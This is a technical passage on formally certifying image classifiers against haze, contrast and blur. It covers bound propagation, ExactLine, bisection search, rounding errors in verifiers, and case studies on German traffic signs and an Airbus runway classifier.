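Bound propagation passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates lower and upper limits on the margin, without searching through cases. A positive lower limit certifies the classification over the whole range. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

The simplest limits are intervals. For haze up to 0.6, the left pixel of the toy picture lies between 0.2 and 0.68, and the right pixel between 0.8 and 0.92. The difference $x_2 - x_1$ is then at least $0.8 - 0.68 = 0.12$, and the penalty is at most $0.68 - 0.5 = 0.18$. This gives a lower bound on the margin of $0.12 - 0.18 = -0.06$, and the proof fails because the bound is negative. The bound is this low because the calculation combines the left pixel at haze 0.6 with the right pixel at zero haze, and no single haze strength produces the picture (0.68, 0.8).

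Using haze as the input layer removes that impossible combination. The two ReLUs now receive $0.6 - 0.6\varepsilon$, which is at least 0.24, and $-0.3 + 0.8\varepsilon$, which is at most 0.18. The margin is at least 0.06, so the proof succeeds.

In deeper networks, intervals again fail to capture that both pixels depend on the same haze. Suppose an extra layer copies the two hazy pixels through ReLUs, which leave them unchanged because they are positive, and the next layer calculates the differences. The margin is exactly the same as before, but the intervals now contain only the range of each copied pixel, so the lower limit on the margin falls back to −0.06 even with haze as the input layer.

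CROWN, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, carries straight-line limits in place of plain numbers. If the input $z$ of a ReLU can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, then

$$a\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l),$$

for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. The upper limit is the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the lower limit, CROWN uses $a = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the graph as small as possible. ReLUs that never switch need no approximation. The method substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a limit on the margin in terms of the input alone.

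In the deeper version of the toy network, the first layer never switches and keeps its exact lines. The penalty's ReLU has inputs from −0.3 to 0.18, so its upper limit is $0.375(z + 0.3)$, and substituting $z = -0.3 + 0.8\varepsilon$ turns that into $0.3\varepsilon$. The margin is therefore at least

$$(0.6 - 0.6\,\varepsilon) - 0.3\,\varepsilon = 0.6 - 0.9\,\varepsilon,$$

which is 0.06 at $\varepsilon = 0.6$. CROWN recovers what the intervals lost.

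For $m$ layers of $n$ units each, CROWN's running time grows in proportion to $m^2n^3$, which is polynomial rather than exponential. Zhang and colleagues certified networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. However, the errors from each switching ReLU accumulate. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), which bounds the output of steering networks in simulated fog, reports that making a network deeper rather than wider, with the same number of units, made the certified limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

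### Cutting the range into pieces

A verifier can tighten loose limits by dividing the haze range and proving each piece separately. Over a piece of length $w$, the interval calculation on separate pixels in the toy example loses at most $0.2w$, because the right pixel can only be out of step with the left one by the amount it changes within that piece. Halving the piece halves the loss. With one piece for the whole range up to 0.6, the loss is 0.12. With three equal pieces it is 0.04, small enough to leave a positive margin:

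| Piece | Least $x_2 - x_1$ | Largest penalty | Lower limit on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Two equal pieces would just miss, because the limit for the second would be exactly zero.

The range needs more pieces near the threshold. At $\varepsilon = 0.64$ the true margin is only 0.004, so the last piece must be shorter than 0.02. Covering the whole range with equal pieces of that size would take 33 calculations. Halving only the pieces that fail covers it with seven pieces after 13 calculations. Most of those pieces lie close to 0.64, and the range from 0 to 0.32 needs no further division.

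Splitting also helps CROWN, because the upper line for a switching ReLU exceeds the true value by at most a quarter of the width $u - l$, and shorter haze ranges make this width smaller. Many ReLUs stop switching within a short piece and cause no error. If the true margin is positive everywhere, enough splitting will prove it in exact arithmetic. If it is negative somewhere, running the network at a point inside each failing piece will eventually find a counterexample.

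This splitting strategy works only with very few parameters. Cutting the haze strength into steps of 0.01 takes 100 pieces. With a second parameter for the haze brightness, the same resolution takes 10,000 pieces, and with a third it takes a million. Splitting thousands of independent pixel values this way is infeasible.

### Following the line exactly

The images between the clear view and solid haze form a straight line, and a ReLU network is linear along short stretches of it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that finds all of those stretches.

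The algorithm starts with the first layer. If a unit's input is $q$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ and $r$ at $\varepsilon = 1$, it crosses zero at

$$\varepsilon = \frac{q}{q - r}.$$

ExactLine collects the crossings that lie in the range and cuts the line there. On each piece, the first layer's outputs are linear in $\varepsilon$, so the second layer's inputs are too. The algorithm finds their crossings, cuts the pieces further, and moves on to the next layer. In the toy example, the penalty's ReLU has an input of −0.3 at $\varepsilon = 0$ and 0.5 at $\varepsilon = 1$, which gives a cut at $\varepsilon = 0.375$.

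Between two neighbouring cuts every score is linear, so the lead over any particular rival is smallest at one of the ends. It is therefore enough to run the network at the cuts and at the two ends of the range. If the correct category leads at all of these points, it leads everywhere. If it does not, a simple interpolation gives the exact threshold. The toy margin falls from 0.375 at the cut to −0.5 at $\varepsilon = 1$, so it reaches zero at

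$$0.375 + 0.625 \times \frac{0.375}{0.375 + 0.5} = \frac{9}{14}.$$

No search over different values of $p$ is necessary.

The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. For $l$ ReLU layers of $d$ units each, the worst-case number is on the order of $d^l$, which is polynomial in width but exponential in depth. Measured counts are much smaller. Sotoudeh and Thakur traced three convolutional networks along lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images, which is equivalent to applying the haze formula with a black haze colour. They found an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces for the three networks, excluding some outliers. Their program often finished in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

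The method is still slow on very large networks such as those built for ImageNet, which took over an hour, mainly because of their large max-pooling layers, which pass on the highest value in each small window. Storing the network's internal values at thousands of cuts could require hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program processes the line in sections. The method does not work for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Verifiers of learned weather handle these with successively finer approximations.

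*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) later applied the enumeration to fog. Each line ran from a clean handwritten digit to a foggy version of it. For a network with 88,010 parameters, 100 lines produced 16,024 points to check, about 160 per line, and finding them took one second. The network correctly classified 96.5% of clean test digits but only 20% of the digits at the foggy ends of these lines.

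The study then used the points to correct the network. It separated the weights that determine which ReLUs are on from those that calculate the values. Changing the second set does not move the cuts, and if only one layer changes, the scores depend linearly on the changes. A standard linear program can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that makes the network classify every point correctly. The repaired network classified all 100 digits correctly at every fog strength along their lines.

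That guarantee did not extend to other digits. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on 10,000 foggy test digits from 19.5% to 65.5% but lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 percentage points. With a well-chosen learning rate, ordinary retraining on points sampled from the same lines reached 79.5% on the foggy digits and lowered accuracy on clean ones by 3.2 points, but it provided no proof for the fog strengths between the samples. With another learning rate, its results were much worse.

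### Rounding errors and bugs

All three approaches are sound in exact arithmetic, but the verifier rounds its calculations, as the deployed network does. It can therefore compute a small positive margin when the true margin is negative.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to produce wrong certificates. They worked with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, and with norm balls around photographs of digits and objects. They first dimmed a photograph until the verifier could only just certify it. Then they used the verifier to find the picture in the ball with the smallest margin, and added random changes of around one part in five million until the network, when run, misclassified it. Because different implementations of the same network round differently, each needed its own search. For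 another verifier, CROWN, they constructed networks whose weights made it give false results.

The dimming step is relevant to haze because it moves the picture towards black, as black haze would. A search for the largest certifiable haze strength also ends close to a margin of zero, where rounding matters most. In the toy example, stopping at 0.64 instead of at the last provable digit leaves a margin of 0.004, thousands of times the typical rounding error in such a small calculation. Natural haze is not chosen to produce the worst rounding error, so this precaution should prevent most mistakes in practice.

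Jia and Rinard argue, however, that adjusting tolerances cannot restore the proof, and that verifiers must account for rounding in both their own calculations and the deployed network. Bound propagation can do this with conservative rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Another option is a quantised network, which calculates with whole numbers and so avoids floating-point error. In ExactLine, rounding slightly misplaces the cuts. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect this to be harmless in practice, but they do not prove it.

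Ordinary programming errors can do more damage. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examined an earlier norm-ball certifier that bounds how quickly a network's scores can change. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which barely affects what the network computes. A bug then caused the certifier to certify 98.42% of 10,000 test digits as correct and robust at a straight-line distance of 1.58. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified digits. Their replacement certifier has a machine-checked proof of its code and calculates with exact fractions, but rounding in the deployed network can still cause a discrepancy.

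### Searching for the threshold

Case splitting and bound propagation check one limit $p$ at a time. A program can find the largest limit for which the proof succeeds by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. It tries $p = 0.5$ first, then 0.75 if the proof succeeds or 0.25 if it fails. After nine halvings, the remaining range is less than 0.002 wide.

This search, known as bisection, works because a classifier that is right everywhere from 0 to 0.5 is also right everywhere from 0 to 0.4, and an error anywhere below 0.5 rules out every limit above 0.5. As the limit rises, the claim that the classifier is right everywhere up to it therefore changes from true to false at a single point. Each answer from a complete verifier places that point in one half of the remaining interval.

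Bisection can miss the first failure if it tests only single haze strengths. Suppose a classifier is wrong between 0.30 and 0.35, correct again up to 0.70, and wrong from there on. Bisection finds a correct answer at 0.5, discards everything below it, and converges on 0.70. If each step instead tries to prove the classifier correct over a whole range, the proof fails for 0 to 0.5 and succeeds for 0 to 0.25, and the search converges on 0.30.

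The single-strength search still gives an upper limit on the true threshold, because it always ends with a strength at which the classifier is wrong. But the threshold may be far lower.

Such gaps do occur in trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to trace the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance network as only the distance to another aircraft varied. They found a stretch of "strong left" advice within a region of "weak left" advice. Evenly spaced samples had missed this stretch. Ghalan and colleagues report a steering network that passed when they bounded its output only at the captured conditions, although its worst case lay at a strength between them.

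An incomplete verifier can use the same search if "unknown" is treated as a failure. The last successful proof then gives a valid lower limit on the threshold, and a counterexample from ordinary testing gives an upper limit, though a gap may remain between them. The program can also reuse earlier proofs. After proving the range from 0 to 0.5, it only needs to examine 0.5 to 0.75 to extend the certificate to 0.75.

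### Standardised colours cancel uniform haze

The methods above are unnecessary when a program prepares pictures by standardising each colour channel, as many do. The program subtracts the channel's average over the picture and divides by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the pixel values spread around that average.

Let a channel of the clear picture have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $C$ be the haze colour in that channel. Uniform haze changes the average to $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon C$ and the standard deviation to $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma$. The standardised value of a hazy pixel is therefore

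$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)x_i + \varepsilon C - (1-\varepsilon)\mu - \varepsilon C}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma} = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The haze cancels out, so the network receives the same input at every haze strength below 1, whatever the haze colour. If it classifies the clear picture correctly, that single result certifies the entire range. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the picture is a solid colour with a standard deviation of zero, so the formula is undefined.

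In the toy example, the clear pixels 0.2 and 0.8 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so they normalize to −1 and 1. At a haze strength of 0.6, the pixels are 0.68 and 0.92, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so they also normalize to −1 and 1. If a final step rescales them to the clear image's average and standard deviation, the margin stays at 0.6 for every haze strength, and the threshold of 9/14 no longer exists.

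The cancellation requires statistics computed from the hazy image itself. Subtracting a fixed average for the whole training set, which is also common, does not remove the haze. Programs that add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero cancel the haze only approximately, and the approximation gets worse as the haze thickens. The argument also fails for gamma-encoded blending and for haze that thickens with distance, because neither changes all pixels by the same linear formula.

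A certificate up to 0.99 would therefore be easy to obtain, but it would not mean that the classifier can read signs in almost solid fog. Below a strength of 1, the uniform formula reduces contrast without destroying information, and standardising restores the contrast perfectly, but a real camera file cannot preserve that much detail. If the digits on a sign differ from its face by 0.4, the difference is 102 brightness steps in the clear picture and only about one step at a haze strength of 0.99.

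Camera noise sets a limit much earlier, because standardisation multiplies the noise, like the contrast, by $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. At a haze strength of 0.70, an error of 0.02 in a pixel value has roughly the same effect as an error of 0.067 in the clear picture. A norm ball that covers such errors needs a radius of about 17/255, twice the larger shift in the CIFAR-10 results.

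## Haze proofs and tests on German traffic signs

Paterson and colleagues tested six networks on hazy photographs of German speed-limit signs and then proved haze limits for two of them. The photographs come from a well-known collection, and how its makers assembled it affects how much we can conclude from the results.

### The photographs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) began as a competition in 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) describe the extended collection, which holds 51,840 pictures of signs in 43 classes. Each picture is cut from a camera frame of 1,360 by 1,024 pixels and shows one sign with a border of about 10%. The pictures range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, according to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023). Stallkamp and Igel (2011) list distance, lighting, weather, partial obstruction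 and rotation among the reasons signs of the same class look different. Some photographs that a haze study treats as clear may therefore already contain haze or rain.

The benchmark's 51,840 pictures show only about 1,728 physical signs, assuming 30 pictures of each. INI, the institute in Bochum that hosts the benchmark, groups the training pictures into tracks of 30, and each track shows one sign that appears nowhere else in the collection. The makers split the collection by track, so no test sign appears in the training pictures. But pictures within a track can be nearly identical, so classifying all 30 correctly may be little more evidence of a network's accuracy than classifying one correctly.

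Networks have little room to improve on unaltered images from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). *DARTS* (2018) reports 39,209 training images, which leaves about 12,630 for testing. The best network on the INI leaderboard labels 99.71% of the test images correctly and makes about 37 errors, while people label 98.84% correctly. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset with 211 sign classes, describes possible improvements on GTSRB as saturated.

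Paterson and colleagues used only the seven classes for speed limits of 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h, which contain 11,220 training pictures and 4,110 test pictures of about 137 physical signs. They scaled the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels.

### Six networks in haze

The study compares two networks at each of three levels of complexity:

| Network | Type | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
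| 1A | Small, ReLU layers only | 0.816 |
| 1B | Small, ReLU layers only | 0.847 |
| 2A | Large, ReLU layers only | 0.868 |
| 2B | Large, ReLU layers only | 0.866 |
| 3A | Convolutional | 0.988 |
| 3B | Convolutional | 0.984 |

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits it to images.

For each picture and network, the program DeepCert searches for the robustness threshold by bisection until the remaining range is narrower than 0.002. It can test individual haze strengths or have Marabou check the whole range from zero upwards. The study tests all six networks and plots each one's accuracy against haze strength.

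The ranking of the networks changes as the haze thickens. 3A is the most accurate on unaltered pictures, but 3B overtakes it above a haze strength of about 0.7, which corresponds to a visibility of 100 m for a sign at 40 m. Among the four networks without convolutions, 2A is the most accurate on unaltered pictures but falls behind others even in thin haze, so choosing among these four by ordinary test scores would give the wrong network for hazy roads.

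Some of the differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The lead of 3A over 3B on unaltered pictures is 0.004, or about 16 pictures. That is roughly half a track, so a single difficult sign could account for it. The lead of 2A over 2B is about eight pictures.

Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch networks as conditions change. It would also need the distance to each sign. At a visibility of 100 m, 3B is the better choice for signs more than 40 m away, but 3A is still better for a sign at 20 m.

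The accuracy curves also don't account for distance. Each point shows the accuracy when every picture has the same haze strength, but real fog puts more haze on distant signs, which fill fewer pixels. No point therefore gives the accuracy to expect at a particular visibility. To calculate that, a tester would have to estimate the distance to each sign, perhaps from its size in the original frame, and add haze accordingly.

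### Contrast and blur

DeepCert also tests two other one-parameter changes. Its contrast formula is

$$x' = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{x - 0.5\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures the strength of the contrast change. Bright pixels become brighter and dark ones darker, while a pixel at 0.5 stays the same. Apart from the limits at 0 and 1, this is the exact inverse of mid-grey haze. Haze draws all pixels towards one colour, and the contrast formula pushes them apart until they hit black or white.

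The limits destroy information. If an underexposed sign has digits at 0.1 on a face at 0.3, both are black from $\varepsilon = 0.6$ onwards, so the number is lost. The same change makes a well-lit sign with digits at 0.2 on a face at 0.6 easier to read, because the face gets brighter while the digits turn black.

For blur, every pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

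A network that handles one of these changes well may not handle another. 3A is the most accurate network over much of the haze range, but 3B does better under the contrast change. 2B does relatively well in haze but poorly under the contrast change. The two formulas make this unsurprising, because reading a faint sign is a different task from reading one with its tones cut off. An engineer would need separate results for every condition the car is likely to meet.

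### The class that haze cannot hurt

DeepCert also breaks the results down by class. 3B withstands more haze than 3A on class 0, which is the 30 km/h sign if the numbering follows the study's list. On class 3, which would be the 70 km/h sign, 3A does better, and 3B misclassifies several pictures in quite thin haze. Paterson and colleagues recommend that engineers check these outliers for a common feature and collect more training pictures like them.

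Haze hardly affects the results for class 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the picture is a solid colour, which both convolutional networks assign to class 1. They therefore label every class 1 picture correctly when the haze hides the sign completely, but they would also assign a completely hidden sign of any other class to class 1. If class 1 is the 50 km/h class, it has the most training pictures of the seven, which may be why it became the default.

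At full haze, the accuracy of both networks equals the share of class 1 in the test set, which is 18% if class 1 is 50 km/h. For the other six classes, the solid colour is a counterexample, so none of their pictures can have a certificate that reaches $\varepsilon = 1$. A class 1 picture could have a valid certificate that reaches $\varepsilon = 1$, but it would not show that the network can read a sign in dense fog.

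This happens because the definition of robustness requires the original label at every strength. At $\varepsilon = 1$ that label clearly does not describe the picture, because nothing in the picture depends on the sign. In a real photograph, camera noise would hide the sign at some strength below 1.

The haze limit should therefore depend on what the car must be able to do. If it has to read a sign at 40 m in a visibility of 100 m, the limit is 0.70, and mistakes at 0.9 do not count against the network. DeepCert helps set this limit by showing examples of each sign at the average haze strength that causes the network to misclassify it, so that a person can judge whether the sign is still legible. The networks have no output for an unreadable sign. Adding an eighth class for unreadable pictures would let a tester give credit for that output in thick haze.

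### Proofs for the two smallest networks

The proofs cover haze for only the two small networks, 1A and 1B. Paterson and colleagues took the first 30 correctly classified test pictures of class 3. For each picture and network, they used Marabou to find the smallest haze strength that causes an error and the smallest pixel shift in a norm ball that does so. They published six of the 30 results. The last two columns give visibilities calculated with the conversion formula for a sign at 40 m. A lower visibility means the network withstands thicker fog.

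| Picture | Pixel shift, 1A | Pixel shift, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B | Visibility, 1A | Visibility, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 | 123 m | 161 m |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 | 200 m | 470 m |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 | 134 m | 86 m |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 | 68 m | 113 m |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 | 83 m | 96 m |
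| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 | 84 m | 72 m |

Picture 114 shows most clearly what the haze proof adds. Both networks have the same norm-ball score of 0.002, yet 1A withstands twice as much haze as 1B. In terms of weather, 1A reads the sign until visibility falls to about 200 m, while 1B already fails at about 470 m. On pictures 4 and 52, the norm ball even favours the wrong network for haze, since 1B tolerates the larger pixel shift and 1A the thicker haze. (For picture 52, the prose of the paper swaps the two networks.)

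The two networks could differ considerably in norm-ball robustness on picture 114 despite their equal scores. After rounding, all the thresholds in the table are odd multiples of 1/512, as they would be if the search reported the last value it tried. If so, the true threshold lies within about 0.002 of the reported one. This hardly matters for a haze threshold of 0.451, but a pixel shift reported as 0.002 could be anything from almost 0 to 0.004. The reversals on pictures 4 and 52 still hold, because their ranges do not overlap.

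The visibilities also assume that pixel values are proportional to light. If the files are gamma-encoded, the networks may fail in much thinner fog than the visibilities in the table imply. For a sign with digits at 0.2 on a face at 0.6, the blend at 0.451 leaves as much contrast as physical white haze with a strength of only 0.16, or a visibility of about 690 m if the sign is 40 m away. Comparing networks on the same picture is more reliable than converting the results to metres.

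### What thirty agreements can show

For all 30 pictures, the haze threshold found by proof equalled the one found by ordinary testing. Testing takes much less computation, so it would be useful to know how often the two agree in general.

Suppose they agree on a share $p$ of all pictures. The chance of 30 agreements in a row is $p^{30}$, and this falls to 5% when

$$p = 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905.$$

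With 95% confidence, the true rate of agreement is above 90.5%. Nearly one picture in ten could still produce a disagreement, and the calculation is valid only if the 30 pictures are a random sample of the population of interest.

The 30 pictures are not an independent random sample. They are the first 30 that qualified, and all belong to one class. Some must also show the same sign, because even the largest of the seven classes has only 750 test pictures in 25 tracks, and so at most 25 different signs. With 25 independent agreements the bound would be about 89%, and with fewer signs it would be lower. The result also applies only to two small networks that misread 15% to 18% of unaltered pictures. It does not show whether bisection would find the right thresholds for 3A and 3B, the only two of the six that anyone would consider using in a car.

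### A truck that fails twice

Paterson and colleagues repeated the study on CIFAR-10. They again trained two small networks (about 48% accuracy), two large ones (about 53%) and two convolutional ones (about 85%). Which network performed best again depended on how thick the haze was. Under blur, the convolutional networks performed best up to a strength of 0.7, then did worse than the simpler ones.

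They ran the haze proofs on the two small networks, 4A and 4B, with 30 pictures. This time testing and proof disagreed for one picture of a truck with network 4A. Testing put the threshold at 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723:

| Haze strength | Answer of network 4A |
|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.050 | Truck |
| 0.0723 to 0.15 | Automobile |
| 0.18 to 0.2 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

The rows show the tested strengths, so the exact points where the answer changes lie somewhere between them.

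To end at 0.365, the test search must have found a wrong answer at 0.5 and a correct one at 0.25. It then skipped all haze thinner than 0.25, including the range in which the network misclassifies the truck as a car.

If the truck were 50 m away, the network would fail at a visibility of about 2 km, while the tested threshold corresponds to 330 m. A visibility of 2 km does not count as fog, so an engineer who relied on the test would expect the network to work on many hazy days when it does not.

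This example shows a weakness of bisection more than of testing in general. The failing stretch is at least 0.078 wide, and a sweep in steps of 0.05 would have hit it twice, at 0.10 and 0.15. The sweep needs 20 network runs per picture and bisection needs nine, but both take very little time. A proof is still needed to rule out narrower failing stretches, but its running time should be compared with that of a fine sweep rather than bisection.

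If the 30 pictures are a random sample, one disagreement is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 15% at 95% confidence. Together, the two sets of 30 pictures suggest that for small networks, thresholds from bisection are usually right but occasionally far too high. Testing alone does not show which pictures have the wrong thresholds.

### How much depends on the random seed

The networks in each pair are of the same general type, but the haze they withstand on the six published pictures differs by up to 0.226. It is therefore unclear how much of a network's robustness comes from its design and how much from chance in its training.

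Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness to norm-ball perturbations varies with the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They stopped training each copy once it reached 99.4% accuracy, then gave α,β-CROWN, a verifier built on the CROWN bounds, five minutes for each of 100 test digits.

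The copies had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For pixel shifts up to 0.007, however, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the digits, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between copies. In a second experiment, networks learned to recognise frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points in that experiment, compared with 0.198 points for accuracy.

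Le and Cao compare these figures with eleven papers on certified robustness. None of the papers reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement any of them claimed was 9.85 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two single networks.

The spread looks less extreme in terms of thresholds. Between shifts of 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified share on MNIST fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in the shift that a copy withstands, or about 14% of 0.007. The certified share at a single limit magnifies small differences when many pictures have thresholds close to that limit. DeepCert avoids this problem by reporting a threshold for each picture. The verifier's time limit may also add to the spread, because a picture that is robust but slow to prove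 counts as uncertified.

Le and Cao also split the 100 pictures into halves to test whether a copy that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST it did, with correlations of at least 0.966 between the halves. For the Mars pictures, the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834, depending on the pixel shift. This weaker result may be partly due to the small size of the halves, which had only 50 pictures each.

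None of this weakens a certificate for a particular network. If Marabou proves that 1A reads a sign correctly up to a haze strength of 0.45, the proof holds however 1A was trained. An engineer with six finished networks can also compare them directly, provided the test pictures resemble what the car will encounter.

One pair of networks at each level is too few to show whether large ReLU networks generally lose accuracy in thin haze faster than small ones, or whether 2A was an unlucky copy. Retraining could also move the point at which 3B overtakes 3A. Le and Cao did not test haze, so how much the seed affects haze thresholds remains unknown. Measuring this would take perhaps ten copies of each network and the same bisection tests, which need little computation.

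### What current verifiers can handle

The lack of proofs for 3A and 3B dates from 2021, and verifiers have improved since then. The report by Ladner and colleagues on the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives some idea of what is possible now.

Its 45 traffic-sign queries all use norm balls, and none covers weather. They cover three networks, with three photographs per network and five ball sizes per photograph, and each query has a time limit of 480 seconds. All three networks are binarised, meaning that most of their weights can only be −1 or 1, which saves memory and energy. They label 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54% of the German test signs correctly. The most accurate network falls to 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese ones, even though the test includes only classes that also exist in GTSRB.

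No program proved any of the 45 queries. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples for 36 and left nine undecided. These networks are hard to verify partly because their units jump between −1 and 1 when the input crosses zero. Straight-line bounds fit a ReLU closely over a short range, but they stay loose over any range that contains a jump, however short.

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, as a comparison with other queries in the competition shows:

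| Networks | Parameters | Numbers that vary | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45, no proofs |
| Convolutional networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200, 127 of them proofs |
| Convolutional network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200, 139 of them proofs |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 of 18, all proofs |
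| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21, 8 of them proofs |

α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGG-16, by far the largest network. But some of those queries change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed mode. The result does not mean that verifiers can certify a network of this size against large changes to the whole image.

The last row is the most relevant to haze. In these queries, one network turns five numbers into a camera picture of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the intended distance. A haze query also uses a few parameters to produce a picture, which a network then interprets. It is simpler in that the haze formula is linear, while the image generator is a large network. But the range of parameters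 makes haze harder to verify. The competition allows the five numbers to vary only within small ranges, while a useful haze certificate has to run from clear air to a strength of 0.5 or more. A verifier would probably have to cut that range into many pieces.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves haze, fog or rain. The closest are slanted handwritten digits, which come from a learned model of the distortion, and tiny camera movements in indoor scenes. But Paterson and colleagues published their code and all their networks, so anyone with a current verifier can try the haze proof on 3A and 3B.

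## Proofs for contrast, blur and camera motion

Clouds dim the light, drops on the lens blur or hide part of the picture, and wind shakes the camera. If a formula with a few parameters describes such an effect, a verifier can model it as extra layers in front of the classifier, as it does for haze.

### Brightness, contrast and colour

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, built such layers for several effects in their tool Semantify-NN. Their formula for contrast and brightness is

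$$x' = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ (1+a)\,x + b)\bigr),$$

where $a$ changes the contrast and $b$ the brightness.

Uniform grey haze is the special case $a = -\varepsilon$, $b = \varepsilon C$, so a certificate for every $a$ from −0.5 to 0 and every $b$ from 0 to 0.5 would cover haze up to a strength of 0.5 in every shade from black to white. Mohapatra and colleagues tried much smaller contrast limits, 0.05 at most. For a sign at 40 m, white haze of strength 0.05 means a visibility of 2.3 km.

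Dimming is simpler than haze. Halving the light multiplies every linear pixel value by 0.5 and every gamma-encoded value by $0.5^{1/2.2}$, or about 0.73. In both cases the image moves along a straight line towards black, so the encoding changes only how far it moves.

Semantify-NN also handles hue, saturation and lightness. As the hue goes round the colour wheel, the red, green and blue values rise and fall along straight ramps, which a layer of ReLUs can reproduce exactly. Mohapatra and colleagues tested these layers on German traffic signs with a network of four layers of 256 units, trained to an accuracy of 94–95%. They used 200 test pictures and chose one wrong category at random for each. Ruling out all 42 wrong categories would give smaller limits. They report average limits, not the share of pictures certified:

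| Change | Norm ball, same range for all pixels | Norm ball, separate range per pixel | Parameter as input | Parameter as input, with splitting | First error found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full circle = 6) | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The norm-ball columns are based on how much each pixel's value could change, with all pixels varying independently within those ranges. With the parameter as input and its range split into pieces, the certified lightness change is 66 times as large as with the better norm ball. This is within 10% of the smallest change known to cause an error, so a better verifier could increase the certified change only slightly.

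### A runway classifier at Airbus

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) reports how many pictures were certified. The network, an Airbus prototype with about 8,000 ReLUs, sorts 32 by 32 pixel grey-scale pictures taken from taxiing aircraft into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It labels 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3%), and the proofs start from those.

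The brightness formula is $x' = x + b$, with $b$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. The contrast formula is

$$x' = \mu + c\,(x - \mu), \qquad 1-\gamma \le c \le 1+\gamma,$$

where $\mu = 0.2585$ is a fixed average brightness. Marabou, the verifier from the haze study, certified these shares:

| Limit ($\beta$ or $\gamma$) | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 88.1% |
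| 0.5 | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.7 | not tested | 42.8% |
| 0.9 | not tested | 21.0% |

The brightness shares exclude 48 pictures whose full analysis, which also included pixel noise, took more than 80 hours. If all 48 counted as failures, the share at 0.5 would be 83.7%.

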